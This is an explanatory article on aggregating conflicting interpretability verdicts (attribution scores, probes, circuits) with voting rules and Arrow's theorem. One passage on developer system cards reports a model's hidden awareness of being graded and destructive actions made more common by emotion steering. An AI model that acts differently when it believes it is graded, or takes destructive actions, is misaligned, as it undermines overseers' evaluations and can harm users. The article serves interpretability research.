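# Aggregating conflicting interpretability verdicts about a model using social choice theory

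## What the methods report and how reports can be combined

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, which are set by training rather than written by an engineer. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are not labelled with what they represent. Researchers have therefore built many methods for working out which parts of a network drive a given behaviour, and these methods often disagree.

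Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many rankings into one, has dealt with a problem of the same form since 1770, when Jean-Charles de Borda read a paper on voting to the French Academy of Sciences. To apply the theory here, one treats each method as a voter and each component of the model as a candidate. A component is any part of the model or its input that a method can score: a word or pixel of the input, a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), or a connection between two such units. Very few published studies apply voting across all the main families of methods. Most existing work combines attribution methods with one another, so much of the theory has to be borrowed from research on elections and committees.

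### Scores, accuracies and subgraphs

An attribution method gives every component a number for its contribution to an output. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines such a method as a function that takes a model and an input with *d* features and returns *d* importance scores. Suppose a toy model computes 2x + y², with inputs x = 3 and y = 2, so the output is 10. One kind of attribution method uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. It returns 2 for x and 4 for y. Another kind sets an input to zero and records how far the output falls, which gives 6 for x and 4 for y. The two methods rank x and y in opposite orders, but neither result is wrong, because the methods measure different things.

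A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes on a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one summary list from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count up to ten shapes on a grid, then trained probes at each layer to recover the count from a single patch. Each probe's result was an accuracy percentage. For patches that contained a shape, it passed 90% only in the final layers.

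Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes a much-studied test in which a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The basic operation, activation patching, runs the model on this sentence, overwrites one component's activation with the value it takes on an altered sentence, and measures how far the preference for "Mary" shifts. Automatic circuit discovery does this for connections, or edges. It works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose patching changes the measurement by less than a chosen threshold.

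That procedure costs a run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which multiplies the gradient at an edge by the difference between the edge's activations on the two sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put its cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. By either route the product is a subgraph, a set of nodes and edges. Researchers then check its faithfulness, that is, how well it matches what the model does. Mueller and colleagues measure this as

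f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the strength of the model's preference between the two answers, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it patched, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference.

### Turning outputs into ballots

A ballot is one method's ranking of the components, most important first. Sorting attribution scores turns them into a ballot but discards the size of the effects. Scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for three components produce the same ballot as scores of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, although the second ranking could easily be noise.

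Most conversions of scores into rankings also discard the sign. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, a 2024 paper on merging attribution methods, orders features by absolute value. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) suggest converting pixel scores from ten attribution methods into rankings of image patches by averaging the absolute scores within each patch. A patch that counts strongly against the label "dog" then ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. Whether losing the sign is a problem depends on the ranking's purpose. Mueller and colleagues found that the literature uses "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they split it into two measures. One measures how well a method finds components that help the model do the task, and the other measures how well it finds components with any strong effect, including harmful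 ones. A ballot for the first goal should keep the sign and rank harmful components last, while a ballot for the second should rank components by absolute value.

A circuit is harder to convert into a ranking because it is a claim about a set. Taken literally, it gives a ballot with two tiers, with everything inside the circuit tied at the top and everything outside tied at the bottom. Many discovery methods score each edge while finding the circuit, and those scores give a full ranking, but the ranking loses the information about which components work only in combination. For example, suppose two attention heads can each stand in for the other. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that removes components one at a time ranks both near the bottom, even though removing both eliminates the behaviour.

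In tests by Mueller and colleagues, patching every edge individually gave the exact effect of each edge but did not always find the best circuits. On the Mary-and-John task, this method came within 0.02 of the full model's behaviour for GPT-2 (0 is a perfect match) but only within 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where two refined versions of the faster approximation reached 0.02 and 0.01. The researchers offer two possible explanations. The exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are patched at once.

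An analyst can get a ballot from probes by training one at each site and ranking the sites by accuracy. A flexible probe can score well by memorising, so the analyst has to choose what to rank by. A common correction, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, subtracts the accuracy that the same probe reaches on randomly assigned labels, which can change the ranking.

All of this assumes that the voters share the same candidates, but often they do not. Barez and colleagues point out that circuit methods may describe the same behaviour in terms of whole sublayers, individual neurons or learned features. Somebody has to translate these outputs into a common list of candidates before combining them.

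### Presence and use

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, carried out such a translation for an existing truth probe and a gradient method. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. The common list was 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's weights, and the other by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

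The two ballots shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Their rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The team then deleted features and measured how often the model's answers flipped. Deleting features near the top of both ballots flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that only the probe ranked highly flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%. But deleting the probe-only features moved the probe's own reading far more, by 0.24 against 0.05. The comparison slightly favors the gradient, since deletion measures roughly what the gradient estimates, and it covers only one probe on one model. Still, the probe's ballot did identify features the probe reads, and the gradient's ballot identified features the answer is sensitive to.

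The method for turning a probe into a ballot that ranks features also mattered. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by direction alone, deleting the top 16 flipped 6.1% of answers. When they also took the features' actual activity into account, deleting the top 16 flipped 17.6%.

In the counting network, probing and patching results conflict in both the middle and final layers. Huang and Chang copied activations between images with different counts. Copying a shape's patch in the middle layers could change the answer from 1 to 2, though probes recovered the count poorly there. In the final layers, where probes did best, copying the patch had no effect. Ranking the layers by each method would therefore produce nearly opposite ballots about the same patches.

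A probe's high accuracy shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer recovered the right answer with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times chance. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with showing that probes can succeed on properties the model does not need for its task.

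Probes can help test whether a model uses the information they detect. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the direction that the probe reads from the activations and then measures the change in behaviour. A large change is evidence that the model uses the information. The absence of a change is weaker evidence that it does not, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. A ranking by the size of the change at least measures use, as patching does, whereas a ranking by probe accuracy does not.

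### Rules for combining ballots

A profile is the full list of ballots, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one combined result. Suppose five methods rank three components as follows.

| Number of methods | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

*Pairwise majority* compares the components two at a time. A ranks above B on three of the five ballots and above C on three, while B ranks above C on all five, so the majorities give the order A B C. Majorities can also form a cycle. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) repeats an example from Condorcet in which sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Producing a ranking from such a cycle requires a further rule.

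*Score averaging* takes the mean of the methods' original scores instead of using ballots. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that Mondorf and colleagues did this for circuits, with an unweighted average of edge scores from four methods. Their own paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), calls the equal weights naïve. The average depends on the sizes of the scores, which ballots discard, so the profile above does not determine the result. Suppose the two dissenting methods score B, C and A at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the other three score A, B and C at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the averages rank them A B C. If those three instead give scores of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, their ballots stay the same but the averages rank them B C A.

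Averaging also needs a common scale, since otherwise the method with the largest numbers dominates the result. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares averaging ranks with three ways of rescaling scores before averaging them, and only the averaged ranks stay the same however each list is rescaled. Opposite signs are another problem, because scores of +1 and −1 average to zero, which makes a component look inactive even though both methods gave it a large role.

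The *median* takes the middle value for each component, so a single extreme score has little effect on it. Applied to ranks, it puts A first (its ranks are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3), B second and C third.

*Borda's rule* assigns points by place. With three components, first place gets 2 points, second gets 1 and third gets 0. B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, A gets 3 × 2 = 6, and C gets 2. The resulting ranking is B, A, C, even though a majority ranks A above B, because B also gets points for ranking above C. Without C, A would rank above B. Rules that rank by points for places are called positional rules, and Borda's is the best known.

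*Reciprocal rank fusion* is another positional rule. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) proposed it for merging search engine results. Each ballot gives a component 1/(k + rank) points, and PyTerrier sets k to 60 by default, according to its *Result Fusion* documentation. With that value B gets 0.0812, A gets 0.0809 and C gets 0.0799, which is the same order as under Borda. The choice of k can change the winner, however. In this profile A and B tie at k = 1, and A wins for any smaller value.

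*Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. A B C has no disagreements with the first three ballots and two with each of the other two, because they put both B and C above A, for a total of 4. B A C disagrees once with every ballot, for a total of 5, and B C A disagrees twice with each of the first three, for a total of 6. The remaining rankings score between 9 and 11, so Kemeny's rule returns A B C.

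The *Schulze method* compares chains of majority wins. A chain from X to Y can pass through other components, and its strength is the margin of its narrowest win. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. In the example, no chain leads to A, since A loses to no other component, and none leads from C to B, so the order is again A, B, C.

| Rule | Result for the five ballots |
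|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A B C |
| Score averaging | depends on the scores |
| Median rank | A B C |
| Borda | B A C |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 60 | B A C |
| Kemeny | A B C |
| Schulze | A B C |

Bhatt and colleagues show that several of these rules choose the result closest to what the methods reported. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the scores, the median minimises the total absolute difference, and Kemeny's ranking minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the reported rankings. Choosing a rule therefore partly means choosing how to measure distance.

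### Compromise or estimate

People may want a voting rule that is fair or one that is likely to give the right answer, and Young traces both demands through the history of voting theory. If voters disagree because they want different things, a rule should find a reasonable compromise between them. Condorcet considered voters who all try to judge the same matter, some of whom get it wrong. Examples are a jury, or a central bank committee whose members share an inflation target and differ only over which interest rate will meet it. Suppose a hundred people choose between two options, each is right 60% of the time, and they split 55 to 45. If their judgements are independent, that split is about 58 times more probable when the majority is right than when it is wrong.

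In interpretability, a combined ranking needs to estimate the correct one. Attribution methods have no interests that it could treat unfairly, and an engineer who wants to know which attention head drives a dangerous behaviour gains nothing from a ranking halfway between a correct one and a mistaken one.

Equal votes suit a fair compromise, but they are a poor way to estimate a fact when some voters judge better than others. For a choice between two options, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so a voter who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. We rarely know how often an interpretability method is right, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues addressed this by training a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They scored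 each method by the chance that it ranks a random edge inside the circuit above a random edge outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, below the 0.44 achieved by ranking edges at random. A voter that does worse than chance should have a negative weight, but one small artificial model is weak evidence for giving one to exact patching.

Kemeny's rule can be justified under both aims. Young describes its result as the median opinion of the voters, and also as the ranking most likely to be correct if every voter judges every pair independently and with the same accuracy, better than one half. If that accuracy is 60%, the five ballots are only 1.5 times as likely if the correct ranking is A B C as if it is B A C, because A B C has just one fewer disagreement with them.

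An estimate also requires all the votes to be about the same fact. If half a jury votes on whether the defendant was in the building and the other half on whether he fired the gun, the combined count doesn't settle either question. Combining a probe's accuracy ranking with patching results has much the same problem, because the probe measures what the model encodes and patching measures what drives its behaviour. The probe's ranking should either go in a profile about what the model encodes or be checked with a test such as amnesic probing before it counts as a vote on what drives behaviour. Even two attribution methods may measure different things, as the toy model with inputs x and y shows.

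Even when methods address the same question, the estimate depends on a noise model, an assumption about how ballots deviate from a correct ranking. Xu and colleagues use P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*)), so the probability of a ballot π falls exponentially with its distance d from the true ranking π*, at a rate set by γ. The standard theory also requires the ballots to be independent, which is hard to achieve when every method examines the same network. Xu and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the explanations come from any underlying true ranking.

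## How often methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

Conflicts like the one between the truth probe and the gradient are common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who named the phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two (88%) almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the results conflicted.

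The interviewees also explained what they count as a conflict. For 21 of the 25, the most important output was the set of top features, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen looked at signs, since a feature that pushes towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against it in another is a clear contradiction. Eighteen cared about the order of the top features, and 16 about the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Differences between the scores hardly mattered, because 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. The LIME method returns the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around one input, while SHAP divides the predicted probability into shares. Without a common scale, an analyst can combine only the rankings, which is the situation Arrow's theorem addresses.

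### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviews into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan.

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.40 | +1.0 |
| Income | −0.30 | +2.0 |
| Age | +0.20 | +3.0 |
| Savings | −0.06 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | +0.04 | +0.2 |

Method 1 ranks the features by absolute score as debt, income, age, savings, years in job. Method 2 ranks them as age, income, debt, savings, years in job. The first four measures below use only the top k features, here with k = 3, and the last two use all five.

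| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain | 3/3 = 1 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign (debt, age) | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same place (income) | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same place and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 7/10 |
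| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is a feature's difference in rank | 0.6 |

The same two explanations therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. The measures also have different chance levels. On average, two random rankings agree on half of all pairs but have a rank correlation of zero.

### Four datasets, six methods

The experiments compared LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, with four gradient methods. LIME and KernelSHAP change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), Gradient×Input, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input.

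The COMPAS dataset describes criminal defendants with seven features, and the models predicted whether each defendant was at high risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but Krishna and colleagues measured it on the top five of only seven features, where two random lists share 71% of their features on average and always at least 60%. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. It was stronger still for a network that sorted news articles by topic, with each word as a feature. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

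On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from the size of the unit scored, but the two pairs also used different methods, which could also explain it.

### How people choose

In a separate study, 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers) compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best, yet in 68% of answers participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

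When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and Gradient×Input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was, and about a quarter were based on a rule that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another third concerned which explanation matched the participant's intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because people use these methods partly to find out whether a model relies on something they didn't expect. In 38% of cases, participants answered "it depends", and one proposed combining the two explanations.

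The researchers also asked 19 practitioners whether they had met such conflicts in their everyday work, and 14 had. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve a conflict, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed an arbitrary heuristic or no solution, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. That is decent evidence that no standard procedure existed in 2022, but a poor estimate of how many practitioners lack one.

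Without an agreed procedure, a developer can also pick the explanation that looks best. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* describes a study in which Brughmans and colleagues compared 12 methods that explain a decision by finding a small change to the input that would reverse it. The methods disagreed substantially across 40 datasets and more than 192,000 explanations, enough that a company could hide a biased decision by choosing among the methods.

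More recent software helps researchers compare methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects circuit-discovery methods in one library so users can check one method's circuit against another's. *Mechanist* (2026) covers 32 methods in 11 families, with guidance on which to use and what to do when one fails.

### Disagreement about language models

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, searched for the circuits that language models use to grade text. Their main method was a form of edge attribution patching. They repeated the search with a variant that changed only the rule for passing scores backwards through the network, and compared the top 200 edges from each. The overlap (edges on both lists divided by edges on either) averaged 0.43 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 for Gemma-3-12B, so the two lists typically shared about 120 edges.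 The overlap between random selections almost never exceeded 0.06.

Automatic circuit discovery, which tests edges one at a time, found circuits that shared few edges with those from the two gradient-based methods, with an overlap of only 0.02 to 0.05. The overlap was higher, at 0.14 to 0.31, for the components that the edges connect. These figures come from just ten pairs of prompts.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that methods largely agree about the key attention heads in the published GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task. One exception is a head in layer 9, which several methods score highly but Integrated Gradients and even direct interventions rank among the lowest. Scores from attribution patching and exact patching can also differ greatly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an R² of about 0.27 between them on a task about completing code documentation, so one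 set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

Methods from the same family tend to agree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods that score how much training examples, rather than components, influence a language model. Methods within each of four families agreed closely, but a method from one family could not reliably substitute for a method from another. A majority vote may therefore be misleading when most of the methods in the majority are closely related.

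Comparisons between probes and other methods are rarer. Tiwari and colleagues found a small overlap between the truth probe's top 200 features and the gradient's, though it was still nine times what chance would give. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a way to locate such a conflict. The method traces one graph of the components that feed a probe and another of those that feed the model's output, then disables the probe-only, output-only and shared parts in turn.

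Developers also apply several internal methods to a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes investigating specific behaviours with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (a kind of circuit), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being graded and suppressing it to see what changes.

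*Section 4b*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports two results that agree. Adding activation patterns for positive emotions such as calm made destructive actions more common, and those emotions were also elevated just before destructive actions in ordinary runs. But both results appear to rely on the same emotion patterns, so a mistake in identifying the patterns would affect both. Published side-by-side comparisons of how a probe, an attribution method and a circuit method rank the same components for one behaviour of a deployed model are hard to find.

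### Three causes of disagreement

**Random error.** Methods estimate their scores from a limited sample of inputs, and some also involve random steps, so even a single method's results vary between runs. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by running their main method on two halves of the same prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.65 to 0.80 on three grading tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their two gradient-based methods overlapped with each other by only 0.41 to 0.43, so sampling noise explains only part of the gap between the methods. Noise matters much more in small samples. On Gemma-3-12B, the overlap between the two methods on entailment tasks averaged 0.54 with the full set of prompts but 0.21 with ten pairs. Sampling noise may also explain some of the very low overlap with automatic circuit discovery.

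More data reduces random error but not systematic error. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six attribution methods for bias towards particular words or positions, and argues that such bias can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed. An analyst can average out the effect of the seed by training several models, but this does not remove the method's own bias.

In the COMPAS experiments, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group. As in the toy model with inputs x and y, the first group measures sensitivity to a feature and the second measures the feature's contribution. Noise would not divide the methods this neatly. In a linear model, the methods within each group would match exactly, given a baseline of zero.

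Even a single named method can measure different things depending on how it is set up. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices that define an attribution, including what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP, for example, adds features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one causes. Suppose a model outputs x, and a second feature z always equals x in the data. Both equal 10 in the case being explained, and each averages 0 across the data. If "absent" means replaced by a random value, SHAP measures what the model computes with, so x scores 10 and z scores 0. If "absent" means unknown, SHAP measures what carries information about the output, and each feature scores 5 because learning z reveals x. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

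Language models add another version of the problem because each word they write depends on both the user's prompt and the words they have already written. A method can give credit to either. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to use scores on the model's own words to answer a question about the prompt.

Noise does not explain the conflict between the truth probe and the gradient either. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their deletion test with five random seeds. With every seed, deleting features that both methods ranked highly changed the model's answers more often than deleting features that only the probe ranked highly. This was also true on statements they had not used to make the rankings, although the rates were closer, at 12% and 9%.

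Two methods can both be correct about the same question and still find different circuits, because a network may contain more than one set of components that can produce the behaviour. Feldhus and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the circuits from their two gradient-based methods overlapped only partly. On most tasks, the two methods' circuits reproduced the models' judgements about equally well.

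Combining valid answers can produce an invalid one. Suppose a behaviour needs either components A and B together or C and D. One method ranks the components A, B, C, D and the other ranks them C, D, A, B. Under Borda's rule, A and C get 4 points each, while B and D get 2 each. A circuit made of the top two would contain A and C, which cannot produce the behaviour.

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. If the cause is random error, the analyst can collect more data or average over repeated runs. If the methods measure different things, the analyst has to decide which one matters. If there are several valid circuits, it is better to report each one whole.

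### Agreement and accuracy

Surveys of disagreement measure how far methods differ, but not which one is right. Two conflicting methods may both be wrong, and methods may agree because they share a mistake. The published analysis of the Mary-and-John circuit includes a backup head in layer 11, but *Matryoshka attribution* found that methods consistently ranked it very low. A backup is easy to miss while the head it stands in for still works, and a unanimous vote among these methods would also leave it out.

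Interventions, an obvious way to settle a conflict between methods, can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch produced the expected output through components that are normally dormant or disconnected.

Some models are simple enough for researchers to know the correct ranking of features. Li, Deng and Barnard (2024), in *EXAGREE*, compared attribution methods with the weights of a logistic regression that predicted people's income. The plain gradient had a perfect rank correlation with the weights, SHAP had 0.48 and a random ranking had 0.18. The gradient's score was almost guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights multiplied by a common factor. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from a reference value, so it would have scored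 higher if the researchers had used contributions rather than weights as the correct answer.

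## Arrow's theorem applied to conflicting evidence

Suppose an attribution method, a probe and a circuit method each rank three attention heads by how much the heads drive a behaviour. The probe's ranking comes from removing the information it detects, as in amnesic probing, so that all three rankings concern the heads' effect on the behaviour.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
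| Attribution | A | B | C |
| Probing | B | C | A |
| Circuits | C | A | B |

Two of the three methods rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever head an analyst names as the most important, two methods rank another head above it. If the analyst compares the heads in sequence, the head left out of the first comparison always wins. Starting with A and B selects C, while starting with B and C selects A. Borda's rule gives every head 3 points, so all three tie.

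Three rankings of three heads, without ties, can combine in 216 ways, and 12 of those produce a majority cycle, so unrelated rankings would produce a cycle about once in 18 times. The top 200 edges of a circuit contain 1.3 million sets of three, so three unrelated rankings of those edges would produce about 73,000 cycles on average. Real methods usually agree more than unrelated rankings would, which makes cycles rarer, but a complete ranking cannot contain any.

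The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this problem also affects rules other than majority voting. He listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have all of them.

### Five conditions

The theorem concerns a fixed, finite set of methods and a fixed set of components. Each ballot is a weak ordering, meaning it compares every pair of components, may contain ties, and is transitive (if x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form.

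- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Three components allow 13 different ballots, counting ties, so three methods can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a weak ordering, never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*, also known as weak Pareto: if every ballot puts x strictly above y, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no method is a dictator. A dictator is a method whose strict comparisons always prevail, so that in every profile, whenever it puts x strictly above y, the result does too.
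- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every method compares x and y in the same way in two profiles, the two results also compare x and y in the same way.

Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two components, no rule meets all five conditions.

Every rule therefore breaks at least one condition. Pairwise majority fails to return an ordering in the opening example. A rule that always copies the attribution ballot meets every condition except non-dictatorship. Borda's rule breaks independence. In the five ballots used earlier to compare rules, three rank A B C and two rank B C A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two B C A ballots change to B A C, A beats B by 8 points to 7. The order of A and B in the result reverses, although each ballot ranks the two as it did before. Kemeny's rule and the Schulze method must break independence too, since they meet the other four conditions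 once a tie-break settles any draws.

### A proof through decisive groups

A group of methods is *decisive* if, for every pair x and y, the result ranks x above y whenever every method in the group does, regardless of how the other methods rank them. By unanimity, the group of all methods is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Shrinking the group repeatedly leaves a single decisive method, which is a dictator.

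*Step 1: a group that wins one pair against full opposition wins every pair.* Suppose the result puts x above y when group G puts x above y and all other methods put y above x. Take any third component z and any profile in which all of G puts x above z. Now move only y, placing it between x and z in G's rankings and above both in all the others.

In this new profile, the result puts x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity. Because the result is an ordering, it also puts x above z. Moving y did not change any method's comparison of x and z, so by independence the result for the original profile also puts x above z. G therefore decides x over z.

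A similar argument shows that G decides z over y. This time, G's ballots rank z above x and x above y, while the other ballots rank x below both. The result ranks z above x by unanimity and x above y by assumption, so it ranks z above y. Alternating the two arguments shows that G decides every pair. For example, if G decides x over y, then it decides x over z, then y over z, and then y over x.

*Step 2: a decisive group contains a smaller decisive group.* We split a decisive group G into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂, and assign the methods the ballots from the opening cycle.

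| Methods | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| All others | C | A | B |

Every member of G ranks B above C, so the result does too. The result must also rank A relative to C, which gives two cases.

- If A is above C, then G₁ has prevailed alone, because every other method puts C above A. Independence makes this hold in every profile with the same pattern of opinion about A and C. By step 1, G₁ is decisive.
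- If A is not above C, then C is at least as high as A. Since B is above C, B is also above A. Only G₂ puts B above A, so G₂ has prevailed alone, and by step 1 it is decisive.

With three methods, at most two such splits are needed to reach a single method. The argument uses each condition. Unrestricted domain makes available any profile the proof requires, and the transitivity of the aggregate ranking links the pairs.

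### Kinds of evidence as voters

The theorem applies to any set of rankings, wherever they come from. Stegenga (2011) applied it to science in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, replacing voters with kinds of evidence and candidates with hypotheses. For example, influenza might spread mainly by direct contact, on large droplets or on tiny airborne particles. Epidemiological patterns, animal experiments, mathematical models and clinical experience may yield different rankings of these hypotheses.

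Stegenga allows several accounts of what it means for evidence to support one hypothesis more than another. On one of them, H₁ ranks at least as high as H₂ on evidence e if e is at least as probable given H₁ as given H₂, or p(e | H₁) ≥ p(e | H₂). Stegenga proves that, with at least two kinds of evidence and three hypotheses, any rule that always returns an ordering and satisfies unanimity and independence must let one kind of evidence override the rest.

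That proof instead starts with a hypothesis at the bottom of every ranking and moves it to the top of one ranking at a time. At some point, changing a single ranking moves the hypothesis from last place to first in the result, and the evidence that gave that ranking is the dictator. Stegenga's appendix defines a dictator as evidence whose ordering the result always copies, including ties. This definition is slightly too narrow, because a rule could follow patching's strict comparisons and use a probe to break its ties. The proof does establish a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is evidence whose strict comparisons the result always copies.

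In interpretability, the hypotheses could be claims such as "head A contributes most to this behaviour", and the kinds of evidence could be the three methods in the opening table. The mathematics is the same. But Stegenga defends the conditions with examples from medicine and climate science, so we would need a separate argument that they are reasonable for interpretability.

### Whether the conditions suit interpretability

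Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before they knew anyone's preferences. An analyst who fixes a rule before running the methods is in the same position, and so has good reason to require an answer for every profile of verdicts. The requirement can still be too strong if some profiles never occur.

Layers of a network are a possible example because they have a natural order. Suppose each method has a favourite layer and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such ballots always gives an ordering, with the median favourite at the top. The opening cycle cannot occur under this restriction, because it requires each of the three components to come last on one ballot, and the middle one of three layers can never come last. Attention heads have no comparable order, so this way around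 Arrow's theorem is mostly limited to questions about where in the network something happens.

Cycles also disappear when two of the three methods always return the same ballot, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad nearly did in the COMPAS experiments. Majority voting then returns their shared ranking, so both methods count as dictators under Arrow's definition and the third has no influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a committee member who adopts the opinions of whoever sits closest and so never loses a vote.

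*Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020) argues that evidence restricts the profiles for a more general reason, namely that it supports a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions. In a patching experiment, one such assumption would be that the altered sentence changes only the information under study. However, Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, warns that ruling out some profiles does not automatically remove the impossibility, because someone also has to show that a rule can meet the other conditions on the remaining profiles. For interpretability, that would require knowing which combinations of ballots the methods can produce.

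The requirement of a full ranking is easier to relax, since most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed cared mainly about the set of top features. One option is to let ties be intransitive, so that A can tie with B, and B with C, while A still ranks above C. Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If all three methods belong to that group, the result ranks one head above another only when all three do.

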